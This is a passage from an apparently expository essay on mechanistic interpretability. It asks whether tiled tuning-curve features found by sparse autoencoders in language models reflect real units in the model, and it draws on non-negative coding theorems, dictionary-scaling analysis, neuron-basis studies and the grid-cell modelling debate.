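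The geometry therefore doesn't show whether a few selective units carry the information or all of them share it. The same ambiguity arises with Haiku's character counts. The curve can be described as a row of bumps, using the ten features, or as waves, using its principal components. Gurnee and colleagues found that pure waves explain at most 10% less of the variance than the same number of principal components, which explain the most variance possible for their number. Both descriptions fit the curve well, so a good fit can't show which one, if either, corresponds to units in the model.

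### When non-negative activity fixes the curves

Neurons can't fire at negative rates, and this rules out many rotations. In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026) prove that under certain conditions this constraint rules out all rotations except those that only reorder the units.

Consider two units with responses a and b. A rotation by a small angle φ changes the second response to

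b cos φ − a sin φ

This is negative wherever the first unit fires and the second is silent. Rotating in the other direction gives negative values wherever only the second unit fires. So if each unit is sometimes active without the other, the pair of tuning curves is unique, apart from its order. Units that never fall silent can rotate slightly without going negative. For example, two cosine units with a baseline of 1.2 can rotate by up to about 9°, which shifts both preferred directions by the same angle. In simulations by Dorrell and colleagues, two well-separated place cells had unique curves, but moving their fields closer together created an overlap that allowed a second pair of curves with the same geometry.

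For larger banks, the theorem uses an ellipse centred on the average response. The ellipse extends from zero to twice the unit's average along each unit's axis, and it may have any tilt that keeps those limits. The curves differ enough to guarantee uniqueness if, for at least one tilt, the response patterns surround the ellipse and touch it only along the axes. Each unit must therefore sometimes be silent and sometimes reach at least twice its average, and the units must vary separately enough to fill the space between these extremes. Dorrell and colleagues suspect that this condition is also necessary, but have not proved it.

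Tiling requires overlap, so it might seem to rule out uniqueness. The compass bank shows that it doesn't. Headings of 15°, 45°, 75° and so on each activate two neighbouring cells equally. The patterns for 15° and 75° have no active cell in common, so they are perpendicular and stay perpendicular after any rotation. Non-negative patterns can be perpendicular only if they share no active unit. But each pattern must still share at least one unit with the next, which makes twelve overlaps for only twelve units. The only possible arrangement is the original one, with the cells perhaps in a different order. (One other rotation survives this argument, but it makes some responses negative at the preferred headings.)

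The theorem also requires more to stay fixed than the distances between patterns that Kriegeskorte and Wei use. A baseline of 26 spikes per second would make all the wave-like units non-negative without changing those distances. Dorrell and colleagues exclude this by fixing the dot products between patterns, which also depend on how far each pattern is from zero activity. They justify this by assuming that the network does its task with as little activity and as small weights as possible, since a baseline would add activity. The number of units also matters, because with a thirteenth, silent unit, a rotation could split one cell's response between two units, each with the same curve at 71% of the height.

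Dorrell and colleagues use the theorem to explain why grid cells form separate modules. Two grid cells from different modules have unique curves unless the frequency of one lattice is close to a whole-number multiple of the other's. The lattice frequencies in the brain are not close to such multiples, so a mixture of the two would not be an equally good code.

### What an SAE and a layer of neurons satisfy

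An SAE easily meets some of these conditions, since its activations can't be negative and narrow features are inactive over most of the range. But nothing in the language model fixes the dot products between the features' activations. The SAE only has to reconstruct the residual stream, and it can do so with 4, 8 or 24 features on the same circle. The theorem takes the dictionary size as given, but the analyst chooses it. At best, the theorem could show that one training objective has a single best set of features at one dictionary size. It may not show even that, because the underlying proof generally requires more units than data points, and an SAE trains on far more tokens than it has features.

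There is also reason to expect an SAE to produce tiles whatever units the model has. Dorrell and Whittington describe a proof that, with unlimited neurons, place-like tuning is the best non-negative code for a variable such as an angle, if nearby values are similar and distant ones are not. An SAE has a different objective from the one in the proof, but it also has non-negative activations and many units. More directly, Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on a circle of points, and the SAEs tiled the circle even though the data contained no tuned units. A tiled family of features is therefore weak evidence that the model contains narrow units, although the curve they tile may be real.

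The residual stream doesn't meet the non-negativity condition, because its coordinates can have either sign. A layer of neurons may meet it. InceptionV1's neurons can't have negative activations, but many recent language models use gated neurons, whose activation is

SiLU(g) × u

Here g and u are two weighted sums of the incoming activations, and SiLU is a smooth function that stays near zero when g is strongly negative and close to g when it is strongly positive. The result can have either sign. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that neurons in one Qwen model have most of their influence at the positive and negative extremes. Counting each neuron's positive and negative sides, or poles, as separate units would make every unit's activation non-negative.

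The model's weights already define the units in a layer of neurons, so establishing that they exist doesn't require the theorem. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the layer would generally change what the network computes. The theorem addresses whether another network that did the same job equally efficiently would have the same tuning curves. Trained language models are not necessarily efficient in that sense.

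### How a growing dictionary spends its features

If tiling comes from the SAE, a larger dictionary might simply cut the same curve into more pieces. Michaud and colleagues work out when this would happen. Suppose the activations contain many concepts, some of which are manifolds, and concept i appears on a share p_i of tokens. An SAE that gives n_i features to concept i has the total loss

Σ p_i L(n_i),  p_i ∝ i^−(1+α),  L(n) ∝ n^−β

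A large α means that rare concepts are much rarer than common ones. A small β means that each manifold rewards extra features slowly but for a long time. At the best allocation, one more feature reduces the loss by the same amount wherever it goes, which gives

n_i ∝ p_i^(1/(1+β)) ∝ i^−(1+α)/(1+β)

If β is larger than α, the number of concepts that receive any features grows in proportion to the dictionary size N. If β is smaller, the number grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), and common manifolds take up an increasing share of the dictionary. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.05, a dictionary ten times larger covers only five times as many concepts.

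Real values of α and β are hard to determine. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial hollow spheres, where the loss kept falling up to at least 10,000 features in the higher-dimensional cases. β was about 0.05 for spheres of six to eight dimensions. To estimate α, they ranked the features of two published Gemma SAEs by how often they fire. The frequencies fell with exponents of 0.57 and 0.74, from which the researchers suggest an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponent in their formula is 1 + α, so these measurements would make α negative and put the SAEs in the harmless regime. The frequencies are only indirect evidence, since tiling itself changes how often features fire.

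The early levelling-off on toy manifolds that vary in distance from the centre is also reassuring. It happened when there were about twice as many features as dimensions, probably because the SAE used one feature for each direction along each axis. By that rule, a curve in six dimensions would take about twelve features, close to the ten that Gurnee and colleagues found for character count. This may be a coincidence, since Haiku's ten features look like a row of bumps rather than the two ends of six axes. Michaud and colleagues say they don't know how ripples affect the result.

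They also looked for signs of fine tiling in trained SAEs. If many features tile one curve, neighbouring features should have almost identical decoder directions. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, only a few features were this close to a neighbour. In one SAE they examined further, whenever a feature's similarity to its nearest neighbour exceeded 0.97, that neighbour never fired in over 250 million tokens. An SAE they trained on InceptionV1 had many more close pairs, but these could be duplicates. The test can detect only very fine tiling and would miss a family of ten features. Neighbours reach a similarity of 0.97 with about 26 evenly spaced features on a flat circle, and with about 36 on the rippled circle from Gurnee and colleagues' toy model.

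### Features that recur across dictionaries

The best evidence against endless subdivision is that Haiku's character-count features recur in dictionaries of different sizes. Gurnee and colleagues compared three dictionaries and found the same gradual widening of the features in each, along with much the same rippled pattern of similarities between decoder directions. They call the features canonical and suggest that the start of the line, where the count is close to zero, fixes the position of the first feature and therefore of the others. They conclude that the runaway tiling Michaud and colleagues describe doesn't occur here. Larger dictionaries may still divide features in another way, as with the three features that cover the same counts but respond differently to line width.

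This shows that the family doesn't depend on one choice of dictionary size, but it doesn't show that the family belongs to Haiku. A method can divide a curve the same way every time because of its own biases. Principal component analysis, for example, gives the same wave-like components each time it is run on the same averages, but that isn't evidence that the model contains those waves as units. All three dictionaries came from the same method, with the same bias toward a few non-negative activations.

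Training the SAE with different random seeds would separate the effects of the anchor from those of the method. On an evenly filled circle, turning all the tiles by the same angle leaves the SAE's loss unchanged, so two runs should produce tiles of similar width at different angles. On an open curve such as character count, the ends should hold the features in place. If features for a circular variable kept the same preferred values across seeds, something in the activations would have to favour those values. Weekdays are a poor choice for this test because the seven days are separate points, which could hold the tiles in place by themselves.

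### Tuning in neurons and attention heads

If the model's own neurons had the same tuning, the family could not be a product of the SAE. Many researchers turned away from neurons because a single neuron often responds to apparently unrelated inputs. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same ones. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this explanation was mostly wrong and that neurons are the readable units. The best-known example used to support superposition was a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks that this neuron detects a V shape common to both.

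Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. He treats the estimate as a rough guide, and it depends on how many weak activations the audit includes and on what counts as one thing. Two researchers raise objections in the same *Media Monitor* summary. Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center puts current understanding of the best models' inner workings at less than 0.01%.

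In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the residual stream. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron could still help with unrelated facts on different occasions. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. A tuning curve based only on what activates the neuron could miss that shared output.

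The list of units would be long even if every neuron were readable. Tigges and colleagues could set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero with only a 2.9% rise in the model's loss. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models and found that larger models need more neurons per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 to 286,000, although the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. A shared description of many neurons would therefore still be useful.

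A neuron can have one main job without having a narrow tuning curve. A neuron that responds more strongly to later years and one that peaks at 1940 would both count as having one job. The clearest evidence that neurons tile a variable still comes from image networks, where researchers found InceptionV1's curve neurons without an SAE. Number units also have bump-shaped tuning curves, but they appear in untrained networks too, so they are weaker evidence that training creates tiling.

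Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 at sizes spanning a 300-fold range. A smaller version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger one had separate neurons for particular kinds. The number of units devoted to a subject therefore depends on how many units are available, in networks as well as in SAEs. But a network's designer sets its number of neurons and the network computes with them, whereas the analyst chooses an SAE's dictionary size.

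Attention heads also exist before anyone analyses them, and in Haiku both the boundary heads and the heads that build the character count show some tiling. This is better evidence of a division of labour inside the model than the ten features are, but the division is much coarser. Three boundary heads can't replace ten character-count units, and they encode the distance remaining rather than the character count.

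To look for finer tiling, a researcher could wrap text at many widths, plot the activation of every neuron in an open model against the character count, and keep the two poles separate. The gate complicates the interpretation. Suppose the counts lie on a straight line, with t running from 0 to 1. An SAE feature can't peak inside the line, but a gated neuron can, because if g rises with t while u falls, their product can rise and then fall:

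SiLU(g) × u ≈ k(t − 0.4)(0.6 − t), for t above 0.4

With a large constant k, this gives a narrow bump centred on 0.5. But at t = 1, the response is negative and 24 times as large as the bump's peak. A plot of only the positive responses would show a neat tile and omit the neuron's strongest response, at the far end of the line. A row of neurons without such tails would be much stronger evidence that the model itself divides the range. Switching off one of these neurons should then affect line breaks mainly at the counts it prefers, unless its neighbours compensate.

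### The dispute over grid cells in trained networks

Tuned units can depend on a researcher's choices even when they are real units in a trained network. Neuroscientists ran into this problem when they used artificial networks to explain grid cells. In one influential approach, a model learns a code that lets a simple decoder recover the activity of simulated place cells. When the model's units can't have negative activity, they develop hexagonal firing patterns, which seemed to show that grid cells are a natural solution to encoding position. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete challenged that conclusion in 2022. The modellers replied, and two further rebuttals followed.

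Dorrell and Whittington identify two main problems. The first is that grid cells appear only with carefully chosen parameters. They consider this interesting but not fatal, because the brain could use those parameters. The second, more serious problem is the shape of the simulated place fields. The modellers used a narrow bell curve minus a wider one, which surrounds each place field with a ring of inhibition. The result depends on this ring, but an ordinary bell curve fits real place cells better.

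The reason is that a bell curve of width σ contains waves of spatial frequency k in proportion to exp(−σ²k²/2), which is largest for the slowest waves. Subtracting a wider curve with the same total volume gives

exp(−σ₁²k²/2) − exp(−σ₂²k²/2)

This is zero at k = 0 and largest at an intermediate frequency. If the narrow curve has a standard deviation of 10 cm and the wide one 20 cm, the strongest waves repeat about every 65 cm. The best code concentrates on waves near this frequency, and non-negativity turns their pattern from square to hexagonal. The modeller's choice of place cells therefore largely sets the scale of the grid before training begins.

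The resulting cells also fall into two groups with orientations 30° apart, whereas all the cells in a real module share one orientation. Adding the task of updating position from movement gives the cells a common orientation. Dorrell and Whittington conclude that grid cells make sense as a code that supports this updating, so trained networks may still explain tuning even though one model failed. That failure does show that a match in tuning curves is weak evidence when the training target already favours those curves.

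The lesson applies differently to language models. Haiku is itself the system under study, so its training data and design are facts about it, not assumptions about another system. The choices open to question come later, when a researcher selects an SAE's activation function, sparsity penalty and dictionary size. One such choice, the type of SAE, caused the borders between weekday features in Llama 3.1 8B to shift.
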